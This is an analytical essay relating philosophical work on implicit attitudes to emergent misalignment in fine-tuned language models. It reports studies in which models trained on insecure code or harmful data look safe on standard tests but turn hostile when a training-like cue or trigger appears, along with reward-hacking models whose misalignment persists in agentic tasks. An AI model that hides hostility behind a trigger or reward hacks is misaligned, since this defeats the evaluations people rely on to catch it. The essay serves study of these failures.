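The sister's devotion responds to nearly everything relevant to her brother, including strikes, visiting days and parole rules. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, the philosopher Neil Levy describes attitudes that do not respond to some plainly relevant facts. An implicit attitude is an evaluation that affects what people do even though they may not know they have it or may sincerely reject it. Psychologists usually measure these attitudes with timed sorting tasks instead of asking people what they think.

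Levy agrees with another philosopher, Eric Mandelbaum, that implicit attitudes are more than associations between ideas. People will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they like has worn, but less if the clothes have been washed since. A mere association cannot easily explain the lower price, because people don't dislike washed clothes. They seem to infer, without noticing, that washing removes some trace of the celebrity. Yet implicit attitudes can also be insensitive to something as basic as the word "not". In experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, a label reading "not poison" bothered people as if it read "poison".

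Levy concludes that implicit attitudes are involved in too few of the same inferences as beliefs to count as beliefs, and that they also lead to some inferences that beliefs would not. He calls them "patchy endorsements". "Endorsement" here means only that they represent something as being so, whether or not the person approves of them.

Levy applies this to responsibility in a companion post, *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*. A good tennis player adjusts to the surface, the weather and her opponent, often without being aware of it, and this patterned sensitivity gives her control. A manager whose implicit bias leads him to choose a weaker male candidate over a stronger woman lacks that control, because he is insensitive to the facts that make his choice sexist. Levy argues that, on theories that require control, the manager is not directly responsible for the sexism of the choice.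 Other theories might give a different answer.

The boundary between patchy states and beliefs may be less sharp than Levy suggests. *A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers 2017) describes an experiment in which people formed implicit preferences for strangers after learning that the strangers were disliked by someone they themselves disliked. This requires combining two negatives correctly. In another experiment, a strong argument for hiring an African American professor reduced people's implicit bias more than a weak one did. Stammers also argues that some ordinary beliefs respond less well to evidence than some implicit attitudes do, so the two kinds of state overlap on a continuum.

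If she is right, the question of whether a state is a belief or a patchy endorsement will often have no definite answer. It is still useful to check several relevant facts to see which ones the state responds to, since an attitude that doesn't respond to a "not" on a label may respond correctly to a negative elsewhere.

### Hostility that returns with a cue

Fine-tuned language models also have gaps of this kind. Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training requests so that the harmful answers look acceptable. Researchers call the third method inoculation prompting when the change is a fixed instruction added to every example. All three methods reduced the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions, often to almost zero. The researchers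 then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% good recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | An answer inside a code template | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
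| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | An answer inside a code template | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat answers | An answer inside a code template | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A mention of a class and a legitimate purpose | Close to 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Hitler's biographical details with an inoculation prompt | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

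Training GPT-4o on one good chat example for every nine of insecure code was enough to make it look safe on the standard questions, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when it had to write them in a code template. Further training on good examples worked much better. In a coding context, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 65% of the time without this further training and 0.41% of the time with it, so little misalignment was left for that context to bring out.

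Some of the smaller figures are less reliable. For the fish recipes, the researchers took 100 answers to each question. They found a rate of 1.4% when the model had to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner, against 0% for an ordinary dinner. That is a difference of one or two answers, which could easily arise by chance between two samples of 100. The 8.7% for the fishing trip is much harder to explain by chance. In the teaching experiment, the cue that affected GPT-4.1 had little effect on GPT-4o, which had a rate of only 0.3%.

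Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency and one tied to particular features, and that the three methods mainly reduce the general one. Good examples in the mixture probably remove the general tendency's usual advantage, because a model that is hostile everywhere fits them badly. The model also learns from them which features separate the two kinds of data.

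The resulting hostility depends on the cue, but when the cue is present, it spreads across subjects as widely as in the original experiment. On the question about the one wish, the rate of hostile answers with the cue was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and lower at larger shares, a pattern that held across several training runs. If one hostile disposition simply grew stronger with more insecure code, the rate should have risen on every question.

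### Masks, reflexes and policies

A behaviour's absence from some contexts has at least three possible explanations. The disposition may be intact but masked, as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. The behaviour may be a reflex triggered by a particular cue, as when a dog barks at every doorbell, even one on television. Or the agent may follow a policy about when to act, like a burglar who breaks in only when the owners are away.

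All three can produce the same record of good and bad behaviour, but they differ in what triggers the switch from one to the other. The burglar responds to what a sign means for his plan. Uncollected post, a dark house and holiday photographs online look nothing alike, but he can infer from any of them that the owners have gone. If he learns that a neighbour is sleeping in the house, the dark windows no longer tempt him. The dog responds to the sound of the bell, whether or not anyone is at the door.

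Researchers can test whether the behaviour depends on what a situation means for the supposed goal or only on how the situation is worded. They can change the wording and keep the meaning, or keep the wording and reverse the meaning. The results support a policy if the behaviour follows the meaning, and a reflex if it follows the wording.

Dubiński and colleagues did something close to the second of these in the experiment on Hitler's biography. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When the test repeated that instruction along with the answer format from training, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. It also did so at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt unexpected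 characters, responding to the words despite the negation, like the people who worried about the "not poison" label.

A second experiment gives a clearer result because its instruction explicitly ruled out the misbehaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. The standard questions about wishes and boredom are not trivia, so a model that followed the instruction as it was meant should have answered them well. With the instruction in place, 21.6% of its answers to these questions were misaligned when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.

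Other results show some sensitivity to meaning. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes reacted to maritime subjects in general as well as to the word "fish". Models inoculated with an instruction to be evil gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one to seek the truth, but did so especially often when the instruction encouraged them to offend people. In the version of the trivia experiment where GPT-4.1 had written its own examples, neither a harmless variant of the instruction nor one with the opposite meaning produced any misalignment. How closely a cue has to match the training depends on the details of that training. With the Hitler data, the same "opposite" instruction affected some training runs much more than others, and a model trained with a different inoculation prompt responded only to wording very close to that prompt.

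A model can respond to a subject without pursuing a goal. Someone on a fishing trip is no easier to harm than someone on a road trip, so an aim to harm people does not explain why only the first gets dangerous advice. A holist could suggest that the model has an aim specific to fish or the sea, just as the sister's concern is specific to her brother. But the sister changes what she does when her brother's circumstances change, and nobody has shown that the model's answers depend on anything beyond the mention of the subject.

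The masking explanation needs a different test, which is to weaken the influence of the good training examples. If those examples hide a hostility that is still present everywhere, it should return even without the cue. If the hostility is tied to the cue, it should stay absent from answers to ordinary questions. The wide range of bad behaviour that appears with the cue fits masking fairly well, because it looks like the original disposition limited to fewer contexts, but it fits equally well with a cue that switches on a general change in tone.

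A cue unrelated to any goal can still trigger a state that belongs to the person. The bang of a firework may make a veteran relive the night his friend died. He responds to the sound by reflex, and would respond to a car backfiring too, but the grief and guilt that follow are connected with much of what he believes and values. Evidence that surface features trigger an agent's hostility therefore counts against the view that the agent chooses when to be hostile in pursuit of an aim, but it leaves open what kind of state those features trigger.

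The most plausible candidate for a policy comes from more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and others, who gave safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. The training removed misalignment from tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. A model with harmful aims might well behave like this, since it can achieve more by acting than by talking. But the safety training consisted of chat, so its effects may have been weaker in an unfamiliar format.

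Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the model agent tasks in which misbehaviour would achieve nothing, and chats in which a harmful answer would do serious damage. A model with a policy should behave better in these agent tasks and worse in these chats, while a model whose safety training had not carried over should still misbehave mainly in the agent tasks.

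## Deciding whether the disposition belongs to the model or to a character it plays

Betley's eight questions differ in subject, but the same character answers all of them. A chatbot plays a helpful assistant unless someone asks for another part, and in most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers question that assistant. This leaves a gap in the holist argument even if every earlier step is sound, because the disposition may belong to the character. In *Othello*, Iago deceives his general, his wife and his friend Roderigo. He is malicious in scene after scene, changes his methods when circumstances change, and acts in keeping with his beliefs about the people around him. His malice has wide spread, a goal and a high degree of integration, but it doesn't belong to the actor who plays him.

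So a holist who calls the hostility "the model's own" has to say what "the model" refers to. It could be the network (the weights and the procedure that uses them), the assistant character, or something that exists only during one conversation.

### How training could select a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a theory that others had already held in some form. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They start from pre-training, which teaches a network to predict text, much of it about people. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, and later training mainly settles what sort of character the assistant is.

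The forum version of the essay, *the persona selection model*, states the theory in four steps:

1. Pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over the characters that the assistant might be, such as a helpful, a rude or a manipulative one.
2. Each later training example acts as evidence. Characters who would probably have given that answer become more probable, and the others become less so.
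3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the wording of the prompt affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. To predict what the system will do, one should ask what the assistant would do.

The second step is Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Some invented numbers show what this implies for insecure code.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After two |
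|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful throughout | 98% | 1% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| Malicious in general | 1.9% | 50% | 48.0% | 93.2% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.1% | 50% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The generally malicious character starts out 19 times as probable as the one who is malicious only about code, and that ratio holds however many examples follow, because both would write the same code. Owain Evans makes this argument informally in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant who sabotages Python code but is otherwise ethical would have a very odd personality, and the pre-training text would contain hardly anyone like that.

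The theory therefore predicts that a disposition will spread widely, and that it should extend to whatever else that sort of character would do. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might. The theory also explains why training a model on insecure code does much less damage when the code is written for a class. Similarly, a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, while a child praised for actual bullying may become a bully.

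The character explanation can also account for hostility that returns when a cue appears, because mixing good answers into the training shifts probability toward characters who are malicious only around code.

The theory explains a lot, but much of the explaining happens after the result is known. Rudy-Hiller's complaint about cares also applies to characters, because someone can usually think of a character who would have behaved in the observed way. When a Claude model said that "3 + 5 = 8" was incorrect and then that it was correct, Marks and colleagues suggested that the network was simulating the assistant badly. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can attribute awkward results to poor simulation. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of update.

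### Playing a character and realising one

If training did select a malicious assistant character, whether anything wants to do harm depends on how the network is related to that character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that the network only plays parts and has no beliefs or goals of its own. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot never settles on an object at the start, as a person would, and only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot holds its character in the same way, as a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on. In their view "it is role-play all the way down", so a user who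 provokes the chatbot into making threats has not uncovered its true nature.

The comparison with acting is weak in one respect, because an actor normally has beliefs and wishes apart from the character's. An actor playing Othello knows that Desdemona is faithful and doesn't want to kill her. If the network has no beliefs or wishes of its own, it can't be pretending. An alternative is to say that the system *realises* the character, which means that states functioning as the character's beliefs and wishes control what the system does, and the system has no other beliefs or wishes.

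In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who use a chatbot are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which may or may not be beliefs and desires in the full sense. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity that depends on the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware.

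One objection is that quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. This seems right, and it means that calling the assistant a quasi-agent does not show that a goal structure lies behind its hostility. We still need to apply the tests described earlier, such as the one with the contrary user and the two bottles, to the assistant.

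The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. Shanahan and colleagues limit their claim to networks that have not been fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and say that the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down after such training. GPT-4o had already had a great deal of it before researchers trained the model to write insecure code. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the distinction matters less once a character can act, since a person swindled by a character still loses real money.

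### Training on a character's answers

If the effects of fine-tuning spread because it changes the character, the effects of examples that plainly express a character should spread further than those of examples that only contain mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as a character who was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They fine-tuned the two models on these answers and, for comparison, on incorrect advice from the earlier OpenAI study.

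The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The evil answers also left scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, nearly unchanged, while the incorrect advice lowered them, so a loss of competence can't explain the difference. Models trained on one of the three subjects showed the character's traits in the others, although evil appeared less strongly than sycophancy and fabrication.

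This supports the theory less than it seems to. The evil answers not only express a character more clearly than the mistaken ones but are also more malicious, and a deflationist would also expect openly malicious text to make a model more malicious. Incorrect advice did cause broad misalignment in GPT-4o, so its failure to do so here may be due more to these two small models, or to a strict definition of misalignment, than to the lack of a character.

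Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether the trait belongs to the model. They trained models on malicious answers to 500 questions that contained a trigger, such as a rare word, and on good answers to the same questions without the trigger. Afterwards, the models expressed the trait much more when the trigger was present, and otherwise stayed near their original level. The same weights can therefore produce both a well-behaved speaker and a malicious one. Anyone who calls the malice the network's own would have to explain why the good behaviour isn't equally its own.

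### What happens to the other characters

Costa and Vicente doubt that choosing a darker assistant character fully explains the effects of harmful fine-tuning. They propose that the fine-tuning also damages a network's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. They had the four models in their study play 100 characters, and each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times.

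They used two measures from an earlier study, *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025). Susceptibility is how much the characters' average ratings differ from one another. Robustness is

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings of one statement)

so a fall of 75% means that the repeated ratings scatter four times as widely.

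| Change from the original model, averaged over four models | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness on the moral questionnaire | −60% | −75% |
| Susceptibility on the moral questionnaire | below the insecure-code figure in every model | +70% |

Most of the loss of consistency therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The earlier study gives a possible reason. It found that robustness depended almost entirely on which company's family a model came from and hardly at all on size, which suggests that a company's later training produces it. More training on top could easily disturb it. (An older abstract by Costa and Vicente gives changes of 55% and 65% for insecure code. It included a DeepSeek model that they later dropped because, after fine-tuning, it answered most of the open-ended test questions with code.)

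The harmful data did have their own effect. Before fine-tuning, 19% of the ratings by GPT-4o's characters were 0 or 5, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure-code model's repeated ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and statement, compared with two pairs for the secure-code model. The insecure-code model could still follow instructions, since it made no mistakes in 300 attempts to look up a number in a table.

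"Collapse" may be the wrong word for this. If the characters were merging, their average ratings should have moved closer together, but susceptibility rose. A person who starts to answer every survey with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" would produce much the same figures, and that is a change in how they answer more than in their character. Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3, using 1,000 characters and the EMERGE study's formula for the effective number of dimensions. In the final layer, the effective number of dimensions was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point, and each kind had a single training run.

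In informal measurements on smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the number of dimensions instead rose after every kind of fine-tuning, including harmless kinds. In the same measurements, which covered 48 to 200 roles per model family, the activations for all the roles shifted in broadly the same direction. The assistant and the default state with no assigned role often shifted further than the typical role. Within each family, the models whose assistant had moved furthest from the other roles gave the most misaligned answers.

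This looks like a change to the whole network plus a further change to the assistant, which is plausible because all the training examples are things the assistant says. The evidence is weak, though, because each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and a control that stayed well behaved also showed the shared shift.

One finding by Costa and Vicente counts against the simplest version of persona selection. When they told the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness lower. Most of the insecure-code models, answering without a role, rated care and fairness high, along with nearly everything else. None of the dark characters they tried produced that pattern.

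### What each possible owner requires

The three candidate owners predict different kinds of spread, and most of the existing measurements bear on only one of them.

| Possible owner | Where the hostility should appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network | In every character it plays, and in text that is not a conversation | Hostility that vanishes when another character speaks |
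| The assistant character | In the assistant's answers on many subjects, in one conversation after another | Equal hostility in characters unlike the assistant |
| A single conversation | In later answers of the same conversation, but not necessarily in the next one | A first answer that gives no clue to the second |

The most interesting evidence that a disposition belongs to the network rather than the character comes from a well-behaved model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and ask for help with an easy dice problem if it lands heads, or for a script to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the network has to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the result that led to the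 task the assistant prefers, whereas the network before its later training gave each result about half the time.

So a preference trained into the assistant also affects lines that the assistant doesn't speak. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the preference itself, that it may have learned to predict stories that go well for the assistant, or that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. Researchers could give the same test to a model trained on insecure code and see whether the coin tends to land on the harmful task.

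A behaviour can belong to the network without belonging to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system misleads its users even though neither character lies, since Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice never speaks. Marks and colleagues think such switching is possible but simple, and are unsure how much of a system's agency lies outside its characters. Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency is exercised through the characters, with reward hacking as a possible exception.

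To test whether a model keeps to one character within a conversation, researchers need to ask it more than one question there. Suppose that one answer in five is hostile. If each conversation settles on either a hostile character or a harmless one, two answers in the same conversation will both be hostile 20% of the time. If the answers are independent, this will happen only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But a hostile first answer may itself make a second more likely, because networks tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. To measure this effect, the researchers should also insert a hostile first answer into the original model's conversations and see how often a second one follows.

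### Crossing situations with characters

Researchers can vary the situation and the character independently to test whether a disposition belongs to the assistant or to the network. They might ask both the default assistant and the tour guide about the one wish, once as a plain question and once with the answer in a code template. The description of the guide should not mention morals, since a "kind nurse" or a "ruthless gangster" would already imply an attitude. Researchers also give the same prompts to a benign control. The invented figures below are the percentage points by which the fine-tuned model's rate of hostile answers exceeds the control's.

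| What the result suggests | Assistant, one wish | Assistant, code template | Guide, one wish | Guide, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the whole network | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A trait of the assistant | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| A reaction to the template, whoever speaks | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| A reaction of the assistant to the template | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

With 200 answers from each model in each cell, a difference of 20 points would have a standard error of about three points, so these patterns would be easy to tell apart. Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If hostility were strongest in the assistant, weaker in characters who resemble it and absent in a pirate, the natural explanation would be that the assistant's hostility was leaking into the characters most like it.

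A model given a character to play may still be acting as the assistant playing that character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge and asked who it was. It identified itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. After they steered its activations away from the direction associated with the assistant, it identified itself as "Judgement". A hostile tour guide might likewise be the hostile assistant playing a guide. Researchers testing whether a disposition spreads across characters should therefore ask the model who it is, repeat the test with this kind of steering, and include stories in which no assistant takes part.

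A result in the top row would also support the holist less than it appears to. If a tour guide, a judge and a pirate all became equally hostile despite having different goals, the hostility would be like an accent that an actor keeps in every role. The characters would show a motive in the network only if they served the same end by different means, for example if the guide recommended a dangerous path and the judge freed a dangerous man. Hostility confined to the assistant spreads less widely, but it could more easily be part of a connected set of aims.

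### A character that is nearly always present

A holist may reply that the distinction between the model and the character matters little. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot deals with the assistant, so for practical purposes the assistant is the agent, and a disposition integrated in the assistant is integrated in the agent. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) supports this reply with a position called realism about characters, which holds that the minded things people talk to are the characters, not the networks. The position leaves open whether the characters are conscious.

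The reply is good enough for someone who wants to know how an ordinary conversation will go. If a village's only policeman takes bribes, the villagers can fairly say that the police are corrupt. But an inspector who has to fix the problem needs to know whether the fault lies with the man or the force, because replacing him will help only if the fault is his.

People who build products on a model often give it a new name, a different job and a page of instructions, and so may replace the character that somebody else tested. A hostile disposition that belongs to the assistant character might disappear when a company turns the model into a tour guide, while one that belongs to the network would remain. The character can also change without anyone intending it. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations can pull a model away from its usual assistant character, and the forum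 version of their essay states that the theory does not assume one coherent assistant in all contexts.

The reply also changes the holist's claim. If the assistant is the agent, then the assistant, rather than the network, must have a goal structure. The breadth of the assistant's hostile answers is no better evidence for a goal structure in the assistant than it was for one in the network.
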